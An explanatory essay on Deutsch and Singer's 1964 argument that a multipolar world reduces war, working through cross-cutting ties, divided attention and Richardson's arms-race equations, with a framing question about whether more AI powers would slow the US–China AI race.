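# Does a world of many powers dampen conflict? The Deutsch–Singer argument and the US–China AI race

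## What were Deutsch and Singer trying to explain?

The Deutsch–Singer argument is a theory in international relations about how the number of powerful states affects the risk of war. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), the political scientists Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued that wars should become rarer and less intense as the world moves from two dominant powers to several. They reasoned that with more powers, states that quarrel over one issue will more often need each other's help on another, and each government will have less attention for any one enemy.

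Six decades later, the argument bears on artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China lead the field, and each has reason to hurry because of the other. *AI racing* means speeding up AI development, at some cost in safety, for fear that a rival will get there first. If Deutsch and Singer were right about war, the rise of more AI powers (possibly the European Union, the United Kingdom, India and the Gulf states) might slow the race between the two leaders. It might also only add more racers. Neither author was thinking of AI, so whether their argument applies depends a good deal on exactly what they claimed in 1964 and the conditions they attached.

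### The setting in 1964

Deutsch and Singer wanted to explain why an international system with more actors should be more stable. The claim was already an established part of *balance of power* theory, the old idea that states keep one another in check by combining against any that grows too strong. Deutsch and Singer called it "one of the most widely accepted and persuasive" corollaries of that theory. Their article works out two mechanisms that could produce the link, precisely enough to allow calculation.

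Other scholars had already begun to make the theory more formal. Morton Kaplan's *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), which Deutsch and Singer cite, sets out six types of international system. Kenneth Boulding, in *Theoretical systems and political realities*, a review of Kaplan's book by an economist, described them in plain words:

- **Balance of power:** a small group of states, typically six or seven, of roughly equal size and strength, as in the Western world of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.
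- **Loose bipolar:** two states have outgrown the rest, which tend to gather around them in loose blocs.
- **Tight bipolar:** the neutrals disappear and the system comes down to two power blocs.
- **Universal:** a body such as the United Nations is strong enough to prevent war among states, which still jockey for position within it.
- **Hierarchical:** that body absorbs nearly all the states, leaving in effect one nation.
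- **Unit veto:** every state, however small, has weapons that can destroy any other state before it goes under itself.

Deutsch and Singer ask whether a balance-of-power system is safer than a bipolar one. Boulding, who thought the loose bipolar type roughly fitted the world of 1958, compared the types of system to markets, which range from many small firms to a handful, then two, then a monopoly. In Kaplan's balance of power, states follow rules, for example that a state should stop fighting rather than eliminate an "essential" member of the system. Boulding objected that Kaplan did not explain how states come to accept such rules or how a state comes to count as essential, and remarked that eighteenth-century Poland clearly did not count as essential.

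Kaplan was modest about what the types could do. In *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics*, Kaplan (1961) described them as abstract models that yield conclusions only under stated conditions. The balance-of-power model, for instance, implies certain kinds of alignment but doesn't predict which states will align with which. Kaplan also envied economists because they can study another competitive market if one turns into an oligopoly. Students of world politics have only one world system at a time, which is partly why the dispute over two powers or many has been so hard to settle.

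By 1964 the two camps of the early Cold War were becoming less united. The Soviet Union and China had fallen out in public, France had tested its own atomic bomb and was acting more independently within the Western alliance, and many former colonies had declared themselves non-aligned. Deutsch and Singer saw this as a shift from the bipolar system of the early 1950s to an increasingly multipolar one. Policymakers used to two camps could reasonably find that alarming, but Deutsch and Singer gave them a reason, with reservations, to welcome it.

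Deutsch's and Singer's earlier interests both show in their argument. Deutsch was born in Prague in 1912 and led anti-Nazi groups there as a student. According to Merritt, Russett and Dahl (2001), in *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, he went to the United States in 1938 for what was meant to be a brief stay, and after the Munich agreement judged it unsafe to go home. By 1964 he was a professor at Yale, known for treating politics as a matter of communication and studying who exchanges messages with whom and how much a government can take in before it overloads. He also doubted that peace requires a government above the states. Merritt and colleagues report that he thought premature attempts to unite states could bring on the conflict they were meant to prevent. That view led naturally to the question of whether some arrangements of independent states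 are more peaceful than others.

Singer, at the University of Michigan, went on to lead the Correlates of War project, which catalogues the wars of the past two centuries. According to the first note to the 1964 article, Singer was then gathering data on its subject. The argument therefore appeared before the evidence that could test it, and is best read as a hypothesis. Nearly twenty years later, in *Estabilidad e inestabilidad en el sistema internacional del futuro*, a paper for a conference in Chile, Singer judged that a solid theory of international politics built on reproducible data was many years away, and chided colleagues who still relied on intuition, mythology or authority.

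### Poles and blocs

A *pole* is a state, or a union acting as one, that is strong enough to shape the whole system by its own means. A system with two poles is *bipolar*, and one with three or more is *multipolar*. *The return of major power war*, an introductory article on polarity from Queen Mary University of London, gives a simple test, which is whether a state can tip the balance of power just by joining one side or the other. After 1945, only the United States and the Soviet Union could do this.

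A state must meet a higher standard to be a pole than to be a great power. The list of great powers that Singer used, which follows the consensus of diplomatic historians, has five members for 1950 to 1965: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could defend themselves without relying on an ally. A count of great powers will therefore usually be higher than a count of poles, so it matters which one a writer means.

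A *bloc* is a group of states that have close ties to one another and oppose another group. *Bloc division* is the extent to which states have sorted themselves into opposed blocs with few ties between them. A system with several poles can still be split into two blocs. The standard example is Europe in the Second World War, when bloc division was extreme. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each needed the others to hold off Germany and its allies, so no two powers dominated the system. But nearly every major state had joined one of two blocs, and the blocs were trying to destroy each other.

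In *Bipolarity and War*, the political scientist Frank Wayman uses this case to distinguish the two ideas, which he calls "power" and "cluster" polarity. He finds that Europe went through all four possible combinations in about half a century.

| Period in Europe | Poles | Bloc division |
|---|---|---|
| After the First World War, before Hitler's rise | Several | Weak |
| Second World War | Several | Strong |
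| Early 1950s | Two | Strong |
| Early 1970s | Two | Weaker |

The bottom row fits poorly with Deutsch and Singer's description of the 1960s as a move towards multipolarity. On Wayman's classification, Europe still had two poles at the end of that decade, but the division between blocs had changed. Alliances had weakened somewhat, and trade and other economic links had shifted much more.

Deutsch and Singer's description is partly defensible because their 1964 argument depends on the number of *independent* actors. A state that takes its foreign policy from the leader of its alliance is hardly independent, so when a bloc loosens, the number of independent actors rises even though no new pole has appeared. "More multipolar" in the article can therefore mean either that new states have grown strong enough to be poles or that existing states have become more independent of their alliance leaders.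 These two changes may affect war differently. They may also affect AI differently, since a government may have money, talent and data centres and still depend on Washington or Beijing for permission to use them freely.

### What "stability" means

Deutsch and Singer defined stability both for the international system and for the states in it. For the system, stability is the probability that it keeps its essential characteristics, that no single nation becomes dominant, that most members survive, and that large-scale war does not occur. For a single state, it is the probability of remaining independent with its territory intact, without any significant likelihood of having to fight a "war for survival".

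A system can be stable even when one of its members is not, as Boulding's example of Poland shows. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland among themselves. Most members of the European system survived the partitions, and none of the three partitioning powers came to dominate it as a result. By those two criteria the system held up well, but Poland's own stability had fallen to zero. The system-level definition allows this because it requires only that *most* members survive.

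The conditions in the first definition can also conflict. The coalition that kept Hitler from dominating Europe did so by fighting the largest war in history. Deutsch and Singer's definition requires all its conditions to hold together, so this outcome counts as a failure of stability, even though the war prevented one country from dominating. Older writers on the balance of power were often more accepting of wars against a would-be conqueror and could regard them as part of how the balance worked.

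Both definitions are probabilities, so stability comes in degrees. One great war in a multipolar age does not refute the claim, nor does one long peace between two superpowers. A pattern over many years and many systems would count against it. Such a pattern is hard to measure because the definition refers to large-scale war. The Correlates of War project, as Singer describes its rules, counts a conflict between sovereign states as an interstate war once it has caused a thousand battle deaths. Many wars of that size do not endanger the system, so the total number of wars may rise or fall while stability in the 1964 sense stays the same.

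Deutsch and Singer distinguish their definition of stability from that of Lewis Fry Richardson, the British mathematician and meteorologist whose equations for arms races they borrow later in the article. In a *Richardson model*, each side's arming rises with the other's arms and falls with the burden of its own. Richardson called such a system stable if it returns to its equilibrium after a disturbance, even if that equilibrium is undesirable. Two rivals who spend a fifth of their income on weapons, and return to that level after every scare or thaw, are stable in Richardson's sense. Deutsch and Singer would still ask how likely those rivals are to go to war and whether both would survive it. An unstable Richardson system can also run downwards, with each side's cuts encouraging deeper cuts by the other, which few people would object to.

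### The limits the authors set

In the article's second note, Deutsch and Singer say their argument leaves out the effects of "any radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons" and the growth of existing weapons of mass destruction to very high levels. This was a large exception in 1964, when the American and Soviet arsenals together held tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. It is also a serious one for anyone applying the argument to AI. If AI radically changes the effectiveness of weapons, as many people in the US and Chinese governments expect, they would have to show separately that the argument's mechanisms still work.

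Deutsch and Singer also denied that multipolarity lasts. In their model, even a multipolar system whose members follow the rules of the balance of power eventually destroys itself. States disappear, and unless new ones replace them, the number of actors falls. In a note, they cite the historian Arnold Toynbee's count of Italian city-states, which fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. Boulding had reached a similar worry through economics. Better communications and organisation raise the size at which a state works best, and cheaper ways of delivering destruction sharpen competition among states, so small states fail as small firms do. Boulding complained that Kaplan's theory left out the forces that set the size of states, and wondered whether only a world state was still viable.

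Deutsch and Singer favoured multipolarity in comparison with tight bipolar systems, the harsher of Kaplan's two bipolar types, which they thought were substantially less stable in both the short and the long run. It is harder to say how much safer a multipolar world would be than a loosely bipolar one, which has neutrals and allies who sometimes disobey and is closer to the world Boulding saw in 1958.

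Deutsch and Singer hoped that a shift towards multipolarity might provide "some valuable time to seek some more dependable bases for world order", provided that the spread of nuclear weapons could be slowed down or controlled. Without that condition, their argument conflicts with arms-control theory. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966), published in the same journal two years after their article, compares the two positions. Traditional theory held that a multipolar balance is more stable than a bipolar one, other things being equal, while arms-control theory generally held that every additional independent nuclear power directly threatens stability. Deutsch and Singer wanted more independent powers without more independent nuclear arsenals, because arming every state would lead towards Kaplan's unit veto system, in which the smallest state can destroy the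 largest.

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, six months after the article came out. In the 1960s a state could, at least in principle, become a more independent power without building a bomb, and West Germany and Japan later did so without one. It is less clear that a state can become a more independent power in AI without acquiring the technology, because acquiring it is how a state becomes an AI power.

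## How do more powers create cross-cutting ties?

A *cross-cutting tie* is a shared interest or partnership between states that oppose each other, or belong to opposed camps, on another matter. Two governments may quarrel over a border while each needs the other's support in a trade negotiation, so both have something to lose if the quarrel escalates. Deutsch and Singer expected such ties to multiply as the number of independent powers grew. As Wayman summarises their reasoning, every conflict in a bipolar world sets the same two sides against each other, so each comes to see the other simply as the enemy.

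### Counting the pairs

Deutsch and Singer called a possible relationship between two independent actors an *interaction opportunity*. It may turn out friendly, hostile or mixed. Each of N actors can deal with N − 1 others, which gives N(N − 1) relationships, but this counts every pair twice, once from each end. The number of pairs is therefore:

N(N − 1) / 2

| Independent powers | Pairs | Third parties available to each pair |
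|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 4 |

Each new power forms a pair with every existing one, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of powers. Going from two powers to six raises the number of pairs from one to fifteen.

The right-hand column matters at least as much. When there are only two powers, there is no third party whose help they both need, who could mediate between them, or whom they could join forces against. They may still have common interests, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in avoiding nuclear war, but they have to pursue those interests through the same relationship that is in trouble.

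The formula counts only independent actors. A government that has promised to stand with its allies can't bargain freely with the other camp, so blocs remove many of the opportunities that the number of states would suggest. The five great powers on Singer's list for the 1950s make ten pairs. Wayman, who defines a bloc as a set of states that all have defence pacts with each other, counts the United States, the United Kingdom and France as one bloc in 1955. If the Soviet Union and China, allied by a 1950 treaty, count as another, only one pair of independent actors is left.

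The break between Moscow and Beijing raises the number of pairs of powers from one to three, and France would raise it to six if it acted entirely on its own.

### Four powers and three issues

Suppose four powers, A, B, C and D, split two against two on each of three issues. The sides might stay the same or change from issue to issue.

| Issue | Fixed sides | Shifting sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB against CD | AB against CD |
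| 2 | AB against CD | AC against BD |
| 3 | AB against CD | AD against BC |

With fixed sides, A and B are always together, as are C and D, and the other four pairs are always opponents. With shifting sides, every pair is on the same side once. A needs C's support on issue 2 and D's on issue 3, so it has a reason to keep its quarrel with them over issue 1 from turning bitter. Both cases have four powers and six pairs, and differ only in whether the powers are divided into fixed blocs.

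Fixed and shifting sides also produce the same amount of opposition. Each two-against-two split puts four pairs in opposition, so three issues produce twelve cases. With fixed sides, the same four pairs oppose each other three times each, while with shifting sides all six pairs oppose each other twice. In this example, cross-cutting ties spread disagreement more evenly among the pairs without reducing the total.

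Whether shifting sides make war less likely depends on how hostility builds up. Wayman proposes that war becomes more likely as more pairs pass a critical level of hostility. If it takes three quarrels to reach that level, fixed sides put four pairs in danger and shifting sides put none. If two quarrels are enough, fixed sides still endanger four pairs, but shifting sides endanger all six. The argument for more powers therefore holds only if the threshold is high or cooperation on one issue reduces the hostility from quarrels over others.

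Cross-cutting ties also need issues of roughly similar importance. If each pair scores +1 for every issue that puts them on the same side and −1 for every issue that divides them, shifting sides leave every pair at −1, so no two powers are especially close or hostile. But if issue 1 counts five times as much as each of the others, as a dispute over national survival might, A and B end up at +3, as do C and D, while the other four pairs fall to −5. The powers are then back in two blocs, even though the sides still change from issue to issue.

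Four powers can split two against two in three ways, which gives 27 possible sequences over three issues. Only three of these keep the same sides throughout, so if sides formed at random, the chance of fixed blocs would be one in nine. In practice, ideology, geography and alliance promises repeatedly push the same governments together. Adding more powers does nothing to stop that if the newcomers choose sides for the same reasons.

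### What the count leaves out

The formula gives the number of possible relationships, many of which may be hostile or hardly exist. John Mearsheimer later used the same count to argue that more powers make war more likely, since any pair of states could go to war.

Wayman found an example of how misleading the count can be. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had grouped all the world's states into clusters by their alliances and applied the pair formula to the clusters. One of the clusters for 1960 consisted of Finland and Mongolia. In a world with ten other clusters, this one raised the number of interaction opportunities from 45 to 55, the same increase that NATO produced as a cluster. Wayman doubted that clusters of minor powers much affected how likely the major powers were to fight, and he counted only the major powers himself.

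A list of AI powers could mislead in the same way. Each government added to the list forms one pair with the United States and another with China, even if neither country needs anything from it.

### Intermediaries and cross-cutting loyalties

Wayman also separates two kinds of help that extra powers can give. An *intermediary* stands between two camps on a single issue and has reasonably good relations with both. It can offer a neutral place to meet, as France did in 1968, when the United States and North Vietnam agreed to meet in Paris. It can suggest terms that neither side could accept from its enemy, as Henry Kissinger did in his shuttle diplomacy in the Middle East. Very occasionally, it can arbitrate the dispute. Wayman thinks intermediaries also moderate the tone of politics in general, because they are not extremely hostile to anyone.

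A cross-cutting tie, which Wayman calls a *cross-cutting loyalty*, requires at least two issues. Egypt and Saudi Arabia fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s, but their shared hostility to Israel kept them closer than they would otherwise have been. The United States and Saudi Arabia differed over Israel, but both wanted to keep radical socialism out of the Arab world.

A third power on good terms with two rivals may carry messages and propose compromises, but its friendship with each of them doesn't give the rivals anything in common. To have something in common, they must want the same thing from the third power, face the same threat, or need each other on some other matter.

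The Egyptian and Saudi example complicates the argument because the two countries were tied by a common enemy. Their relationship softened because each was hostile to that enemy. As with the shifting sides, opposition moved from one relationship to others instead of disappearing.

Wayman also warns that a government that feels threatened on one issue has an incentive to inflame another issue that will split its opponents. Arab governments were not drawn to Soviet-style communism, but the Soviet Union won favour with the more militant of them by arming them for war against Israel. The Saudi monarchy, threatened by Arab radicals, could protect itself by taking the lead in financing the struggle against Israel.

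In the four-power example, C and D face A and B on issue 1, while A and C face B and D on issue 2. The more C inflames the dispute over issue 2, the harder it will be for A and B to work together on issue 1. C couldn't do this if the sides were the same on every issue. Cross-cutting ties can therefore give governments both a reason for restraint and an opportunity to divide their opponents by stirring up other disputes, and the number of powers doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

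### Why should a tie restrain a quarrel?

The idea that overlapping ties keep conflict within bounds comes from the study of societies and is much older than the debate about polarity. In *Federalist 10*, written in 1787 to defend the proposed US constitution, James Madison listed the interests that arise in civilised nations, including landed, manufacturing, mercantile and monied ones. He argued that a large republic contains so many interests that a majority is unlikely to unite around one of them and oppress everyone else. Madison was more worried about oppression than war, and he assumed there would be a legislature, which states do not have above them. Its main task would be to regulate the competing interests, even though legislators too often judged disputes in which they had a stake.

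The German sociologist Georg Simmel applied a related idea to individuals. As Frank Pinner explains in *Cross Pressure*, an encyclopedia article, Simmel saw each person in a complex society as standing where many social circles intersect. American researchers later looked for the effects of this on voters. A voter whose friends support one party and whose business associates support another is under *cross pressure*, and voters in this position tended to be less partisan, decide late, and vote less often. David Truman, one of the pluralists who saw democracy as a contest among many overlapping groups, thought that interest groups would avoid extreme positions if their members also belonged to other groups.

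Lewis Coser went further and argued that conflict can help hold a society together. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), he wrote that many crisscrossing conflicts prevent a society from splitting along one line, because people are only partly involved in each. Looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), Coser mentioned somewhat similar approaches by the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf and the anthropologist Max Gluckman. Deutsch and Singer drew directly on this literature, citing an article by Dahrendorf on social conflict.

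Gluckman's work is the closest to world politics because it covers people with no government to keep the peace. His main example was the Nuer, cattle herders in present-day South Sudan. In *The Peace in the Feud* (1955), he argued that their conflicting loyalties limited their feuds. A killing obliged the victim's kin to take revenge. But kin lived scattered among other groups and married into them, so a man called on to avenge a death might have neighbours and in-laws on the other side, which gave him good reasons to settle. Times Higher Education, discussing a later book of his, summarises the thesis as "divide and cohere".

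*Competing Loyalties, & Cross Cutting Ties* (2006), a short teaching essay, uses the term *multiplex* for relationships in which the same people are linked in more than one way. Such links can turn people into peacemakers, but they also give people mixed motives that others find hard to read. A state that offers to mediate a war while selling weapons to one side raises the same doubts about its motives.

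In *World Politics as a Primitive Political System*, Masters compared the rivalry of sovereign states to the "ordered anarchy" of the Nuer. But Gluckman had accepted that people do take revenge and wage feuds when they live far enough apart or have too few ties. Great powers are often far apart, and their ties on security matters may be thin, so Gluckman's argument may not hold for them.

The evidence for the Nuer was also weaker than the example's fame suggests. In *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*, an exchange between Okamura and Glickman, Okamura defended a modest reading of Gluckman, in which divided loyalties do not always prevent disputes but do stop them from spreading, especially locally. Glickman replied that the claim that cross-cutting ties limit fighting was important but "as yet unsubstantiated".

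The comparison has a problem even if Gluckman was right. In the encyclopedia article *Feud*, the anthropologist Leopold Pospisil distinguishes feuds, which take place within a shared political order, from wars, which take place between groups that have none. The shared order may be no more than a go-between whom both sides recognise. Among the Kapauku of New Guinea, whom Pospisil studied, men of the same confederacy usually fought with sticks, and nobody died, but when confederacies fought each other, they used bows and arrows, killed people and burned houses. If the shared order is what keeps fights from becoming deadly, ties between great powers may restrain conflict much less than ties between Nuer villages do.

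Cross pressure may not make individuals more moderate. Pinner writes that people may respond by withdrawing from the decision, weighing the alternatives carefully, or escaping the discomfort by committing more fiercely to one side and shutting out anything that favors the other. Pinner found no theory or data to predict which response a person would choose, but thought that threatening situations might make people less able to live with divided loyalties. If the same is true of states, cross-cutting ties would be least reliable in a crisis.

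### More groups, less violence?

If the number of groups were what mattered, countries with more ethnic and religious groups should have less internal violence. The anthropologist M. G. Smith compiled data that can test this. They cover 166 sovereign states from 1932 to 1982 and include coups, revolts, riots, massacres and many measures of each society's composition. Smith died in 1993 before he could analyse them.

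The analysis that followed covered 162 of the states and gave the opposite result. Countries with more ethnic groups tended to have more guerrilla and revolutionary war, and the number of ethnic groups alone accounted for 21% of the variation in such war. The number of religious groups, a country's area and, to a much smaller extent, its age as an independent state together accounted for 28% of the variation in overall violence. More elaborate measures of pluralism, such as whether some groups ranked above others, had no meaningful correlation with violence.

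These results are correlations, but they undermine the inference that a society with more groups will be more peaceful. They don't refute the idea of cross-cutting ties, because a count of groups doesn't measure how much their memberships overlap. A country may have ten ethnic groups, each with its own religion, region and political party. Such a country is highly plural but has almost no cross-cutting ties, much like the four powers with fixed sides.

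Political freedom predicted violence better than diversity did, although this conclusion also relies on other studies, since Smith measured freedom only for 1982. Where power was centralised and undemocratic, serious violence was likely whatever the mix of groups. Some of the moderation that pluralists credited to overlapping membership in mid-century America may therefore have come from its elections, courts and civil liberties. The great powers are not subject to anything comparable.

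## How does divided attention slow a hostile spiral?

The other half of Deutsch and Singer's argument applies even if the powers have nothing in common. A government can watch and plan against only so much at once. If several powers compete for its attention, each gets less, and Deutsch and Singer expected a quarrel that gets less attention to be less likely to grow into a war.

### Sharing out attention

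A government's *share of attention* for another actor is the fraction of its limited foreign-policy attention that goes to that actor. In a world of N independent powers, each deals with N − 1 others, so the average share is 1/(N − 1).

| Independent powers | Average share for each other power |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 6 | 20% |

Most of the fall comes early. The third power halves the average share, while the sixth lowers it by only five percentage points.

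Deutsch and Singer supposed that "some minimum percentage of a nation's external attention is required" before that nation starts to behave in ways that tend towards armed conflict. The number of powers a peaceful world needs therefore depends heavily on that minimum. If it were 30%, the average share of attention a power gives each of the others would drop below it once there were five powers, but if it were 10%, that would take twelve.

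The reasoning fits Deutsch's interest in politics as communication. A signal is harder to pick out amid more noise, and a threat from one capital is harder to notice amid news from all the others. The 1964 article cites Colin Cherry's book *On Human Communication* and a 1957 article in which Deutsch made a related argument about how the public comes to feel about a quarrel with a foreign country.

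Average attention per rival can mislead, because a government need not spread its attention evenly. A threshold still limits how many serious quarrels it can have. If a quarrel is serious only when it takes more than 30% of a government's attention, the government can have at most three, however many other powers there are. But the number of dangerous pairs can still rise with more powers. Six powers form fifteen pairs, compared with one pair in a two-power world, and in as many as nine of the fifteen both governments could be above 30%. The *proportion* of pairs in danger would then fall from all of them to 60%, even though the total had risen.

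The threshold also applies to each government separately. A state may pay almost no attention to a neighbour that pays a great deal of attention to it.

In *International Subsystems*, Haas (1970) reported that scholars of the 1960s expected multipolarity to bring less preoccupation with any one set of states and fewer arms races, but also more conflicts, with less predictable outcomes. Haas complained that these hypotheses had gone largely unexamined.

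### Richardson's equations

Deutsch and Singer used divided attention mainly to explain arms races. As Wayman summarises it, a government that has to watch more poles is less likely to enter the kind of escalating race that Richardson described.

Richardson was a Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War and began writing equations for the causes of war while he was there. A wider audience met them only in 1960, when *Arms and Insecurity* appeared after his death. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations for two countries as:

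dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the first country's level of arms and y is the second's. The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the speed at which x is changing. Three things determine it:

- **Reaction (ky):** the more arms the rival has, the faster the first country arms. The coefficient k measures how strongly it reacts.
- **Fatigue (−ax):** the more arms the country already has, the more the expense holds it back. The coefficient a measures how strongly.
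- **Grievance (g):** a constant push from old resentments or ambitions, which would remain even if the rival had no arms at all.

In the second equation, l, b and h do the same work for the other country.

If the two rivals are equal in every respect, so that x = y, k = l, a = b and g = h, the first equation becomes dx/dt = (k − a)x + g. When the reaction coefficient k is smaller than the fatigue coefficient a, arms eventually level off at g/(a − k). When k is larger than a, every increase provokes a bigger one and arms grow without limit.

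Suppose the fatigue coefficient a is 0.5 for both sides, with time in years. If the reaction coefficient k is 0.4, each side's arms settle at 10g. If k is 0.8, they eventually grow at a rate of 0.3 a year, doubling roughly every two years and four months. For unequal rivals, the race is unstable when the product of the two reaction coefficients exceeds the product of the two fatigue coefficients (kl > ab), according to Scheffran (2020) in *Weather, War, and Chaos*.

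Richardson also allowed for cooperation, such as trade, which offsets some of the threat. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016), a short article on the model, gives the resulting equation for the two sides' combined defence budgets. When k exceeds a, there is a tipping point above which the combined budget climbs and below which it falls. For the European alliances of 1909, Richardson put the tipping point at £194 million, and the actual total was £199 million. Taken literally, a cut of slightly more than £5 million could have reversed the race. More cooperation could have done the same without any cut in arms, because it raises the tipping point.

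### Adding attention to the equations

Richardson's k can now be split into two parts. Let K be a government's *total reactivity*, meaning how strongly it would react to a rival that had all of its attention. Let s be the share of attention the rival actually gets. Then:

k = sK

Two equal rivals are stable, in Richardson's sense of returning to a level after a disturbance, only if s is less than a/K. With illustrative values of K = 0.8 and a = 0.5, s must be below 62.5%.

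| Share of attention for the rival | Reaction (k) | Growth rate (k − a) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.3 | Arms grow without limit |
| 75% | 0.6 | 0.1 | Arms grow without limit |
| 50% | 0.4 | −0.1 | Arms level off |
| 25% | 0.2 | −0.3 | Arms level off sooner and lower |

In the most persuasive example of this mechanism, a third power appears and takes half of each rival's attention, and their runaway race levels off even though neither rival has become friendlier.

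Richardson's model also gives a reason for the threshold, which is only an assumption in the attention argument. The threshold is the share of attention at which reaction and fatigue balance, so it varies between pairs of rivals. Rich countries that barely feel the cost of their weapons have a low fatigue coefficient, a. If a were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the threshold would fall to 25%, and a rivalry that took up only a third of each government's attention could still escalate without limit.

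Distraction on one side can be enough to prevent a spiral. Suppose one government gives the rivalry 90% of its attention and the other gives it 40%. Their reaction coefficients are 0.72 and 0.32, which multiply to 0.23. This is slightly less than the product of their fatigue coefficients, 0.25, so the race is just stable. The more attentive government may still end up much better armed, which brings its own dangers.

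### What if every power is a rival?

The calculation so far has treated each pair of governments in isolation. With three mutual rivals, each government gives half its attention to each of the other two, and each pair considered separately looks stable, with a growth rate of −0.1. But each government is arming against both rivals, so its two reactions of 0.4 add up to 0.8, the same as its reaction when it had only one rival.

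The same thing happens with any number of powers. If all N are mutual rivals and each divides its attention equally, it reacts to each of its N − 1 rivals with strength K/(N − 1). The factors of N − 1 cancel, so total arms still grow at a rate of K − a, or 0.3.

Richardson's own extension of the model to three nations is even more pessimistic. Smith notes that each pair of nations can be stable while the three together are not. Richardson did not divide a country's attention among its rivals, so in his version adding a third equal country doubles the hostility each one responds to, and a race starts as soon as k exceeds half of a. The table compares his assumption with Deutsch and Singer's, using a = 0.5 throughout.

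| Mutual rivals | Growth rate if k stays at 0.4 for every rival | Growth rate if a total of 0.8 is shared among rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Limited attention therefore does help, in that it stops additional rivals from making the race faster. It doesn't make the race any slower.

Governments may not ration their reactions in this way. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, which Smith mentions as a historical example of the sort of reaction Richardson had in mind. Under this rule, Britain reacted to the sum of the two fleets, so having two rivals instead of one did not weaken its reaction to either. Ministers' time may be scarce, but following a rule for ordering ships takes little of it.

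Fear of coalitions can make an arms race worse. Hunter (1980), in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, compared several arrangements of three countries. When all three were hostile to one another, the model predicted that the race would grow without limit, because each country feared that the other two would combine against it. When two were openly allied against the third, arms rose until the weaker side approached parity, then levelled off.

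Hunter's result fits poorly with Deutsch and Singer's argument, because an alliance of two against one is a small step towards blocs. A plausible explanation is that the alliance removes one of the three hostile relationships. The pace of arming may depend more on how many enemies a state has than on how they are distributed.

### Where the attention has to go

Divided attention slows a hostile spiral if some of it goes to relations that aren't hostile. In a ring of five powers, for example, each might be a rival of its two neighbours but on ordinary terms with the other two. If each power divides its attention equally among the other four, its two rivals together get half. Its total hostile reaction is then 0.4 and the growth rate is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so arming levels off.

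The race is stable, but it levels off at 10g, five times the 2g that each power would keep if it reacted to no other power.

In the ring, as in any system where every government gives a proportion p of its attention to hostile relations, total arms grow at a rate of pK − a, regardless of the number of powers. With K and a as before, arming levels off as long as p stays below 62.5%. If six powers each divide their attention equally among the other five, arming levels off when each has three rivals (60%, just under the limit), but total arms grow at a rate of 0.14 when each has four (80%).

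The attention argument therefore depends on the argument about cross-cutting ties. New powers slow the race only if they bring business that is worth a government's time and isn't about fighting anyone, such as a trade agreement, a border to settle, or a shared river. Time spent with allies can also be hostile. Suppose six powers form two blocs of three. Each power has only three rivals, but if its meetings with its two allies are mostly about how to beat the other bloc, nearly all its attention is hostile and p is close to 100%.

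Dilution can also fail if the two largest powers mostly ignore the newcomers. Suppose they give each other 90% of their attention. Their reaction coefficient is then 0.72, so their arms grow at a rate of at least 0.22, however many other powers there are. The rate could reach 0.3 if the remaining 10% also went to rivals who were arming against them.

To stop that race, the other powers would have to claim more than 37.5% of each giant's attention for peaceful business. If each claimed 5%, it would take eight of them. If each claimed 15%, three would be enough. How much attention Washington and Beijing actually reserve for each other is an empirical question, but the arithmetic suggests that we can learn little about the race from a list of capable governments unless we also know what the two leaders need to discuss with them.

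Total attention may also not be fixed, because a government that feels overstretched can hire more analysts, open new embassies or create a new command. If K doubled as a result, the limit on s would halve, to about 31%. Attention can also shift quickly. In a crisis, a president may drop everything else, and a rival that had 25% of the government's attention on Monday may have nearly all of it by Wednesday. Divided attention therefore seems more likely to slow a long build-up than to calm a crisis, which is when wars often start.

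### Do arms races follow the equations?

According to Smith, Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments do sometimes stop to think, and several features of the model also limit how far we can rely on the calculations above.

Scheffran points out that the model gives each nation complete knowledge of the other's arms and an instant reaction to them. Real governments know less and often assume the worst, and a government that pays less attention to a rival will probably know less about it. Kenneth Waltz, Deutsch and Singer's best-known opponent, thought that divided attention would lead to miscalculation. In the model, this means a smaller s could come with a larger K. If halving its attention made a government guess so pessimistically that K doubled from 0.8 to 1.6, k would return to 0.8, cancelling the benefit. Even if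 K rose only to 1, k would reach 0.5, the same as a, and arms would no longer level off.

Countries may also not be reacting to each other in the first place. Smith cites the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who studied how weapons systems come about and thought that domestic pressures mainly determine each country's armaments policy. If a defence ministry and its contractors would build the same missiles whatever the rival did, giving the government other foreign problems will not slow them down. The usual evidence, that two countries' spending rises together, can't settle the question, because they may be reacting to each other, responding to their own domestic lobbies, or afraid of a third country.

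Smith reviewed the literature and found limited evidence in military spending data of the stable relationships that Richardson's equations describe. India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 were one of the better cases, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The results also depend on choices such as which exchange rate to use and whether to count money or warheads, so someone who tries enough combinations can usually find one that confirms what they already believed.

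Even a perfect model of arming would leave out the decision to fight. Richardson suggested that exponential growth in arms could lead to war, but Smith remarks that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead. Richardson also knew that some wars had started without an arms race. Slower arming is therefore only indirect evidence of a lower risk of war.

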